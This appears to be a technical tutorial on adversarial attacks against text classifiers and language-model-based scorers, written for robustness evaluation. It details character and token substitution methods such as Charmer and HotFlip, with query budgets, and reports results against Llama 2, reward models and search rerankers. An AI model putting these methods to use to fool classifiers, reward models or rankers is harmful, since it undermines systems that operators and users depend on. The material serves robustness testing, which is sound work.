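Changing five characters with Greedy Attack reduced the news classifier to the level of random guessing, which is 25% for four classes. The researchers measured agreement with the classifier's original predictions, so the starting point was 100% rather than its test accuracy of 90%. In one example, five changes moved a story about the broadcaster Howard Stern from Business to World. Three of them turned "satellite" into "satihlhte".

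In a separate test on film reviews, the researchers let four of the attacks alter as many words as necessary to change the classifier's label. Five crowd workers then judged each text as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers counted a text as correct only if a majority chose its true label.

| Attack | Words changed | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 0 | 89.0% |
| Greedy Attack | 2.1 | 84.4% |
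| Saliency-FGSM | 9.2 | 80.7% |
| Delete-1 | 18.2 | 77.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 25.8 | 81.6% |

Greedy Attack and Delete-1 choose positions in almost the same way, so most of the difference between 2.1 and 18.2 words must come from the replacements. Deletion scores identify sensitive positions well, but masking those positions is a weak way to use the scores.

The human results also depend on which replacements the attacker allows. For film reviews, the journal version limits Greedy Attack to words with nearby vectors in GloVe, a public set of word embeddings. Words with nearby vectors don't always have similar meanings. In one review, the attack replaced "fantastic" with "unconvincing" in a description of the cast, which reversed the reviewer's opinion. The preprint allowed any of the 500 most frequent words. Human accuracy fell by 10.5 percentage points in the preprint and 4.6 in the journal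 version. The word list may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests also differed in the number of judges and the rules for the number of changes.

Workers saw 200 successful Gumbel Attack examples from each dataset, with a fixed number of changes per text. Changing two words per film review lowered human accuracy from 83.3% to 75.8% and the classifier's accuracy by 25 percentage points. Changing ten characters per news text lowered human accuracy only from 93.3% to 91.2%, but lowered the classifier's by 46 points.

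Gumbel Attack was the fastest method on all three datasets, even after the researchers spread its training time over the test texts. Its altered reviews also fooled other classifiers about as often as they fooled the original target, while Greedy Attack's were less effective on other classifiers. An evaluator with a few texts and no tight limit on queries would still do better with Greedy Attack, because it finds more of the changes that work.

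### Updating the positions after each change

Greedy Attack ranks the positions only once, although each change can alter which position matters next. In the small classifier, masking the second character has no effect at aa but raises the score by 1.33 at ba. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) criticize the single ranking in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* and also point out that Greedy Attack cannot insert characters. Their attack, Charmer, recalculates the ranking after every edit.

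Charmer tests each position by replacing the character with a space, or by deleting it if it is already a space. It also tests inserting a space in every gap between characters and at both ends. A 200-character text therefore takes 401 queries per round, before Charmer tries any other characters at the best positions. A text that needs four edits takes about 1,600 queries for the rankings alone.

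The table shows results for a BERT classifier on AG News. The distance is the number of characters an attack inserts, deletes or replaces, so attacks that replace whole words tend to have larger values. Charmer-Fast is a faster version of Charmer.

| Attack | Success rate | Distance from the original | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 98.5% | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Charmer-Fast | 95.9% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
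| TextGrad | 85.9% | 55.4 | 8.0 |
| GBDA | 42.1% | 17.8 | 13.9 |

Charmer succeeded more often than the two gradient-based attacks without using a gradient. But it could make any character edit, while the other two replaced tokens, each with its own penalty for changing the meaning. The results therefore show that an attack can work very well with position tests and exact queries, but not that these estimate the effect of a given substitution better than a gradient does.

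Testing every position in a long text takes many queries. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (2024) describes a search that needs fewer. It drops each half of the text in turn, continues with the half whose removal has the larger effect, and repeats until one word is left. For 200 words, this takes about 16 queries instead of 200. The search can miss an important word if another word in the same half has the opposite effect, because dropping both together may barely change the score.

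## Choosing an estimator and checking that it works

An evaluator choosing among these methods needs to know how much computation each one takes on their text and vocabulary, and which substitutions it tends to miss. If the attack has a low success rate, the classifier may be robust or the gradient estimates may have been bad, and the evaluator has to run further checks to find out which.

### Costs and blind spots

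The table assumes a text of 200 tokens and compares an alphabet of 70 characters with a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. F stands for forward passes and B for backward passes. Unless a row says otherwise, the counts are for choosing one substitution.

| Method | Access | V = 70 | V = 30,000 | Source of bias | Source of variance | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scoring of every substitution | Scores | 13,800 F | 6 million F | None | None | Changes that only help in combination |
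| One backward pass (HotFlip) | Weights | 1 F, 1 B | Same | Curvature between embeddings | None | Good tokens with low estimates |
| One backward pass, best 32 rechecked | Weights | 33 F, 1 B | Same | Curvature, when shortlisting | None | Good tokens outside the shortlist |
| Gradient at a mask in every position, best 32 rechecked | Weights | 232 F, 200 B | Same | Curvature around the mask | None | Good tokens outside the shortlist |
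| 32 reference tokens at one position, best 32 rechecked | Weights | 64 F, 32 B | Same | Curvature around the references | Choice of references | All other positions |
| Relaxed mixtures (GBDA), whole attack | Weights | 1,100 F, 1,000 B | Same | Mixtures are not texts | Gumbel noise | Insertions and deletions |
| Sampled texts with gradients (TextGrad), one attempt | Weights | 420 F, 400 B | Same | Curvature at the samples | Choice of samples | Tokens outside its 50 candidates |
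| Score-function estimate, 32 texts | Scores | 32 F per update | Same, but far noisier | None | The rest of each sampled text | Tokens it rarely draws |
| Pooled averages, 100 texts per token | Scores | 7,000 F | 3 million F | Samples differ from the original text | The rest of each sampled text | Effects specific to the original text |
| Position tests, then every token at 20 positions | Scores | 1,580 F | 600,000 F | The test token may misjudge a position | None | Positions that respond only to certain tokens |

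Only the query-based methods that try every token get more expensive as the vocabulary grows.

### Which method to use

Exact scoring has no estimation error, so it is the best choice for single substitutions whenever the evaluator has the time and budget for it. Judging by the run times of Charmer, the query-based attack from the previous section, a BERT news classifier can process roughly 900 texts per second on one A100 GPU. At that speed, 13,800 queries take about 15 seconds and 6 million take almost two hours. At the price Zang and colleagues paid for a commercial sentiment service, the smaller search would cost about $28 and the larger about $12,000.

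Strict rules about preserving meaning can make exact scoring practical even for words. The strict rules that Berger and colleagues examined allow about 0.72 candidates per word, or about 144 for a 200-word text. An evaluator can try them all in less time than most of the estimators in the table would take.

If the attacker has the weights and a large vocabulary to search, the computation saved by a gradient shortlist far outweighs the risk. With 32 rechecks, the shortlist takes the equivalent of about 35 forward passes instead of 6 million. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu and colleagues found that the gradient-based attack HotFlip took 0.06 seconds per text on short film reviews, compared with 0.5 for TextFooler, which finds important words through queries. On restaurant reviews of up to 200 words, the times were 0.6 and 8.0 seconds.

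The attacker must also decide how to divide the shortlist among positions. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) criticises a version of HotFlip that picks a position at random and tests only the best tokens there. If none of them helps, the next round may pick the same position. In the small classifier, this search has a 50% chance of starting at the second position of aa, where no substitution raises the score. The paper argues that the five best tokens from every position make a better shortlist than the 150 best from one position. For a 200-token text, this shortlist requires 1,000 rechecks, which take about one second at the speed above.

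An attacker who lacks the weights but has a short list of candidates should still score each one exactly, testing positions first if the text is long. Sampling from a token distribution is useful when no such list exists, or when the attacker needs to combine changes that each do little alone.

Training a network to generate attacks makes sense when there are many texts to alter. At the speeds given earlier, the network that Gil and colleagues trained to imitate HotFlip+ has to alter about 14,000 further texts before it makes up for the time spent collecting its training examples. Training can be worthwhile sooner if the attacker will lose access to the classifier's weights, since the trained network doesn't need them.

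### Charmer

Charmer combines the position tests described earlier with exact scoring. In each round, it

1. tests every place where it could make an edit
2. keeps the 20 places where the test raises the attack score most
3. tries every character of the alphabet, and a deletion, at each of those places
4. keeps the text with the highest score, and stops if its label has changed.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the margin as the attack score and allow up to 10 rounds, or 20 for the longer news texts. For a 200-character text and an alphabet of 70, a round takes 401 + 20 × 71 = 1,821 queries, whereas trying every character at every place would take 401 × 71 = 28,471.

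The researchers chose 20 places after testing different numbers on film reviews, with only one edit allowed. Success rose with the number of places, but only slightly beyond 20. Choosing the same number of places at random worked much less well, so the position tests provide useful information about where to edit. They added only about 0.25 seconds per text.

Charmer edits the string before the tokeniser splits it, so it doesn't depend on the classifier's vocabulary. It can search an alphabet of 55 to 233 characters, depending on the dataset, even when the classifier has 30,000 word pieces.

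The table extends the earlier AG News comparison to SST-2 (film reviews) and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question). All attacks target BERT. "Edits" is the average number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced. Charmer-Fast keeps one position per round instead of 20.

| Attack | SST-2 success | Edits | Seconds | QNLI success | Edits | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 83.4% | 12.2 | 9.3 | 47.2% | 11.9 | 13.9 |
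| TextGrad | 94.0% | 21.6 | 19.9 | 77.4% | 30.0 | 4.5 |
| Charmer, gradient version | 97.5% | 2.7 | 1.1 | 81.2% | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Charmer | 100% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 97.7% | 1.9 | 9.2 |
| Charmer-Fast | 100% | 1.7 | 0.3 | 94.7% | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The gradient version is the fairest comparison because it makes the same kinds of edit. It gives each candidate text a weight, feeds the classifier the weighted average of their embeddings, adjusts the weights by gradient ascent, and then picks the candidate with the largest weight. On AG News, it succeeded on 86.9% of the texts with 7.3 edits, while the query version succeeded on 98.5% with 3.7 edits in nearly the same time. Exact scoring therefore finds better edits than this relaxation. The relaxation may be particularly crude here because splitting one word piece into two shifts all the later tokens, so the average mixes the embeddings of unrelated tokens.

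Charmer-Fast also worked on Llama 2-Chat 7B, a 2023 language model that the researchers prompted to act as a classifier. To save time, they first masked whole tokens to find the ten most important, then tested positions only within those. On SST-2, the attack succeeded on 95.5% of the texts with 2.6 edits, compared with 85.8% and 20.9 edits for TextFooler. On QNLI, it succeeded on 93.5% with 2.4 edits, compared with 64.0% and 18.0. Skipping the token step raised success on QNLI to 96.8% but almost doubled the time. The researchers did not run GBDA or TextGrad on Llama 2, so these results only compare Charmer with other query-based attacks.

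### Comparing estimates with exact scores

The most direct way to check an estimator is to run the classifier on a sample of substitutions and compare the true changes in score with the estimated ones. Rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree over the whole sample. Top-K recall is the share of cases in which the K highest estimates include the best substitution.

Rank correlation and recall can disagree. For the four possible substitutions at aa in the small classifier, the Spearman correlation between estimated and true changes is −0.33. The worst substitution, ca, has the highest estimate, so top-1 recall is zero. But the best one, ba, has the second-highest estimate, so a shortlist of two still includes it. With a large vocabulary, correlation can be high while recall is low, because an estimate may separate harmful tokens from harmless ones but order the best tokens almost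 at random. Cardoso and colleagues found something similar within the top 1,024 tokens for features of Gemma 2. Recall therefore matters more to an attacker who rechecks a shortlist.

Measuring recall requires a different sample from measuring rank correlation. A thousand random substitutions are enough to estimate rank correlation with a standard error of about 0.03, but they probably won't include the best of the 6 million possible substitutions. For recall, an evaluator can score every token at a few positions. Each position takes 30,000 queries, or about half a minute at 900 texts per second.

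*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* reports such a comparison, in which the gradient identified the best token 9% of the time and one of the top ten 58% of the time. An attack that uses the gradient's first choice without checking it would therefore usually miss the best substitution.

If the estimator uses random samples, the evaluator should also repeat the estimate with new samples. If the two runs rank the tokens differently, the estimator needs more samples. If the two rankings match but differ from the ranking by exact scores, the problem is bias, and more samples won't help.

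### Comparing with random choices

An estimator should also do better than random choice with the same number of queries. DiscreteZOO did not do so on film reviews, where random replacements succeeded about as often with far fewer queries (see the section on queries).

Randomising one part of an attack and leaving the rest alone is more informative. Berger and colleagues did this with an attack that visits the most important words first and tests candidate replacements for each. When replacements did not have to preserve meaning, the attack succeeded on 99.6% of film reviews, with 154 queries on average. Visiting the words in random order gave the same success rate but took 173 queries and changed 20% of the words instead of 17%. The importance ranking therefore contributed little to the attack's success, which came mostly from testing candidates on an easily fooled classifier.

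*How Perturbations Propagate* isolates the choice of token by comparing HotFlip's substitutions with random tokens at the same positions. It tested six language models, changing 5% or 30% of the tokens. HotFlip raised the loss more in every case, so its gradients carried information about which tokens to choose. The comparison doesn't account for the time needed to compute gradients, so it can't show whether an attacker would do better to use that time trying more random tokens.

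### Raising the budget and relaxing the rules

If the attack's success rate is still rising at the largest budget an evaluator has tried, the classifier's measured accuracy overstates its robustness. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, for example, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked passage-retrieval models with random edits meant to make an irrelevant passage rank first for a search query. One of the models had been trained on such edits.

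| Budget | Ordinary model | Model trained on random edits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 beams, 8 variants each, 128 steps | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| 16 beams, 16 variants each, 512 steps | 99.7% | 78.0% |

The larger search can test up to 131,072 variants per passage, 16 times as many as the smaller one. Training made attacks harder, since the ordinary model failed more often under both searches, but most of the protection seen with the smaller search came from stopping early. An evaluator who ran only the smaller search would conclude that training had almost solved the problem.

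An attacker who can replace every token with any other can turn the text into an example of another class, so the success rate should approach 100% as the budget grows. If it levels off well below that, the search is probably stuck or has no useful signal.

Rules that limit edits can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the Charmer attack on a film-review classifier with a defence that maps similar spellings to the same code. Earlier tests of such defences had allowed at most one edit per word, using only lowercase letters, and had barred edits to the first or last character and to words shorter than four letters. Under these rules, Charmer succeeded on 1% of the texts. Allowing characters other than lowercase letters raised this to 98%, and dropping all the rules raised it to 100%. An evaluator should therefore report the rules with the success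 rate, and check that a real attacker would have to follow them.

### Saturated outputs

A classifier can hide its weaknesses by being extremely confident. Suppose the small classifier reports a probability for the correct class,

P = 1 / (1 + exp((S − 3)/T)),

where T is a temperature that divides the margin, S − 3. At T = 1, P is 0.95 for aa and 0.88 for ba, so an attacker can see that ba is a step in the right direction. At T = 0.05, P is so close to 1 for all seven texts that keep their label that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. No single substitution at aa changes the reported probability, so a greedy search has nothing to follow. The gradient of P also vanishes. But bc and cc still change the label, so the classifier is exactly as vulnerable as before.

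In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Raina, Tan and colleagues ran this experiment on DeBERTa, a transformer classifier for film reviews. They rescaled its logits to make it overconfident or underconfident without changing its predictions. They also tested a classifier trained with DDi-AT, an adversarial training method. The table gives accuracy under three query-based attacks: TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words, and DeepWordBug, which edits characters.

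| Classifier | No attack | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.0% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Rescaled, overconfident | 89.0% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Rescaled, underconfident | 89.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
| Trained with DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |

The first three rows describe the same classifier, so every altered text that fools one version fools the others too. Their accuracies differ only because the attacks fail to find those texts. Underconfidence has a smaller effect, probably because tiny differences between probabilities still give the right order until rounding removes them.

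DDi-AT appears to work about as well as the overconfident rescaling, and for much the same reason. It trains classifiers that are almost 100% confident. The researchers traced this confidence to a step that normalises gradients during training. Adding that step to ordinary training, with no adversarial examples, raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 47.2%.

Raina and colleagues recommend rescaling the logits at test time and repeating the attack, which removes most of the apparent robustness. An evaluator who has the logits can also use the margin as the attack score. Dividing all the logits by the same number divides every margin by that number, so the order of the candidates stays the same.

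### Trying a second estimator

Gradients can mislead an attacker even when the outputs are not saturated. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes how to merge a classifier with a second model that exists only to distort the gradients. The merged model makes similar predictions, but its gradients point to the first token or to stop words, and HotFlip becomes much less effective. Query-based attacks such as Charmer don't use these gradients, so an evaluator who ran Charmer as well as HotFlip would probably notice the difference.

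The second estimator should not share the first one's weakness. Overconfidence affects both gradients and probability-based queries, so Charmer with probabilities would be a poor check on HotFlip for a saturated model. Texts altered to fool another classifier are not affected, because making them requires no information from the target.

Failed transfers prove little, however. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried texts altered for one classifier on another, the highest success rate was 55%, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. On AG News the highest rate was 10%, although direct attacks succeeded on nearly every text. Xu and colleagues suggest a reason in *Elephant in the Room*. TextFooler tends to stop as soon as a text crosses the target's decision boundary, and another classifier's boundary may be slightly different. An attacker who wants texts to transfer can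 continue until the wrong class has a clear lead, as GBDA does with its constant κ.

### Scoring the text the classifier receives

The tokeniser may split the final string into different tokens from those the attack selected, as happened with GBDA, and this can undo the attack. Suppose the small classifier's tokeniser also has a merged token for the string cc, and that this token and the padding that fills the empty second position both have an embedding of 0. The optimiser selects the token c twice, for a predicted score of 6. The tokeniser then converts the resulting string into the merged token followed by padding, which scores 0.

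In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the way text is split into tokens can matter on its own. For example, a tokeniser might normally encode "revolution" as a single token, although the word could also be split into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". The researchers trained Llama-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters, on questions about the letters in words, using only the normal splits. They then changed how the tokeniser split the questions, without changing any characters.

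| Splits in training | Normal splits | Random splits | Splits chosen to cause errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 94.0% | 64.2% | 6.1% |
| Random, over the whole text | 94.8% | 97.6% | 69.6% |

An attack on the first model could therefore appear to succeed almost every time without changing the text. If users can only submit strings, all of these attacks would fail, because the tokeniser always returns the normal split. They would threaten only a system that accepts token sequences directly.

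Questions about letters are probably an extreme case. When the researchers gave a larger model, Llama-8b, ten normally split examples and a randomly split question, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 79.5% on a test of everyday physical reasoning and from 92.0% to 84.6% on a test of cause and effect. Even so, the 2% mismatch rate that Guo and colleagues measured for GBDA means about four changed tokens in a 200-token text.

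The remedy takes one query per text. The evaluator decodes the final tokens to a string, runs it through the complete classifier, including the tokeniser and any text cleaning, and counts a success only if the label still changes. An attack can also run this check on each shortlisted candidate during the search, to avoid wasting queries on texts that will fail at the end. Charmer and other attacks that edit strings don't need the extra step.

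### When the altered text means something else

A text that passes all these checks may still differ in meaning from the original. *Elephant in the Room* assesses each of its four requirements separately. It uses the classifier's accuracy to measure how well the attack works. To measure similarity to the original text, it uses BLEU for word overlap and a sentence encoder for meaning. For fluency, it compares the probabilities that a language model assigns to the two texts. Human judges assess the label.

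They first tried a BERT model trained to classify sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, but it classified incoherent strings of words as acceptable. They also calculated word overlap and fluency only for successful attacks, because a failed attack that changes nothing would get a perfect score.

The table compares attacks on a recurrent network that classifies restaurant reviews and was 96.8% accurate before the attacks. The fast gradient method is one of the attacks described earlier that round altered embeddings to the nearest words. Both measures have a maximum of 100.

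| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Word overlap (BLEU) | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, weaker setting | 92.5% | 92.6 | 66.5 |
| HotFlip, stronger setting | 75.3% | 80.0 | 38.1 |
| TextFooler, weaker setting | 86.5% | 92.6 | 88.7 |
| TextFooler, stronger setting | 73.6% | 88.5 | 84.1 |
| Fast gradient method, weaker setting | 93.0% | 34.6 | 17.4 |
| Fast gradient method, stronger setting | 72.7% | 2.7 | −33.6 |

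The three attacks produce very different texts at about the same accuracy, so success rates alone don't show the most important difference between them. HotFlip keeps most of the original words but loses much of the meaning, since changing one adjective can reverse a review. TextFooler preserves meaning better because it only substitutes similar words and checks that the whole sentence stays similar to the original.

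Crowd workers then judged 50 texts from each of three attacks at two levels of success. They rated how well each text paraphrased the original and how natural it sounded, and labeled its sentiment. The workers rated HotFlip's texts as poor paraphrases despite their high BLEU scores. The sentence encoder and the fluency measure matched the workers' ratings better. Some of each attack's success came from changing the text's sentiment.

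Fluency measures can also favor the wrong edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of three sentences, with lower values indicating more predictable text. "This film is good" scored 137, "This film is bad" scored 237, and "This film is goodd" scored 1,045. A fluency penalty based on these scores would therefore penalize the harmless typo more than the change that reverses the meaning.

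An evaluator can correct for changes of meaning by having people label a random sample of the successful adversarial texts, then multiplying the attack's success rate by the share that keep their original label. With a sample of 100 texts, the standard error of that share is at most 5 percentage points. For TextGrad's attack on film reviews, the corrected success rate is 93.5% × 43.5%, or about 41%. This figure is rough because Hou and colleagues' annotators only saw reviews that a rival attack had also altered successfully.

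### Does training against one attack protect against others?

Developers often train a classifier on texts altered by an attack and then report its accuracy under the same attack, which can misrepresent its robustness. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews altered by either Charmer or TextGrad and tested each version with two attacks, one limited to a single character edit and one that replaces words.

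| Trained on | Accuracy, no attack | Success of one character edit | Success of word replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| Charmer's texts | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| TextGrad's texts | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training on character edits gave no protection against word replacement, and training on token replacements gave none against character edits.

Tamber and colleagues tested more combinations on three kinds of text-scoring model. The results below are for rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. The middle columns give the average number of steps an attack needed to move an irrelevant passage to first place, counting a failed attack as 512 steps. In the third attack, a masked language model suggests the replacements. The last column shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised the passage's score.

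| Trained against | Random edits | HotFlip | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% |
| Random edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% |
| HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% |
| Altered embeddings | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% |
| All four | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% |

Protection carried over fairly well between random edits and HotFlip, both of which make many small changes. It did not carry over to inserted sentences, and training on inserted text made the rerankers slightly easier to attack with small changes. Training on altered embeddings helped little against HotFlip, as in the earlier results for news and domain names.

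These patterns varied between models. For reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, training on inserted text also made the other attacks harder. Larger models weren't consistently safer. HotFlip succeeded in 86% of attempts against a reward model with 1 billion parameters, 68% against one with 3 billion and 88% against one with 8 billion.

Combining the four kinds of training gave the broadest protection and did not reduce the rerankers' accuracy on ordinary searches. But it mostly slowed the attacks. With up to 512 steps, HotFlip still succeeded in 94.5% of attempts against the reranker trained all four ways, compared with 97.9% against the untrained one.
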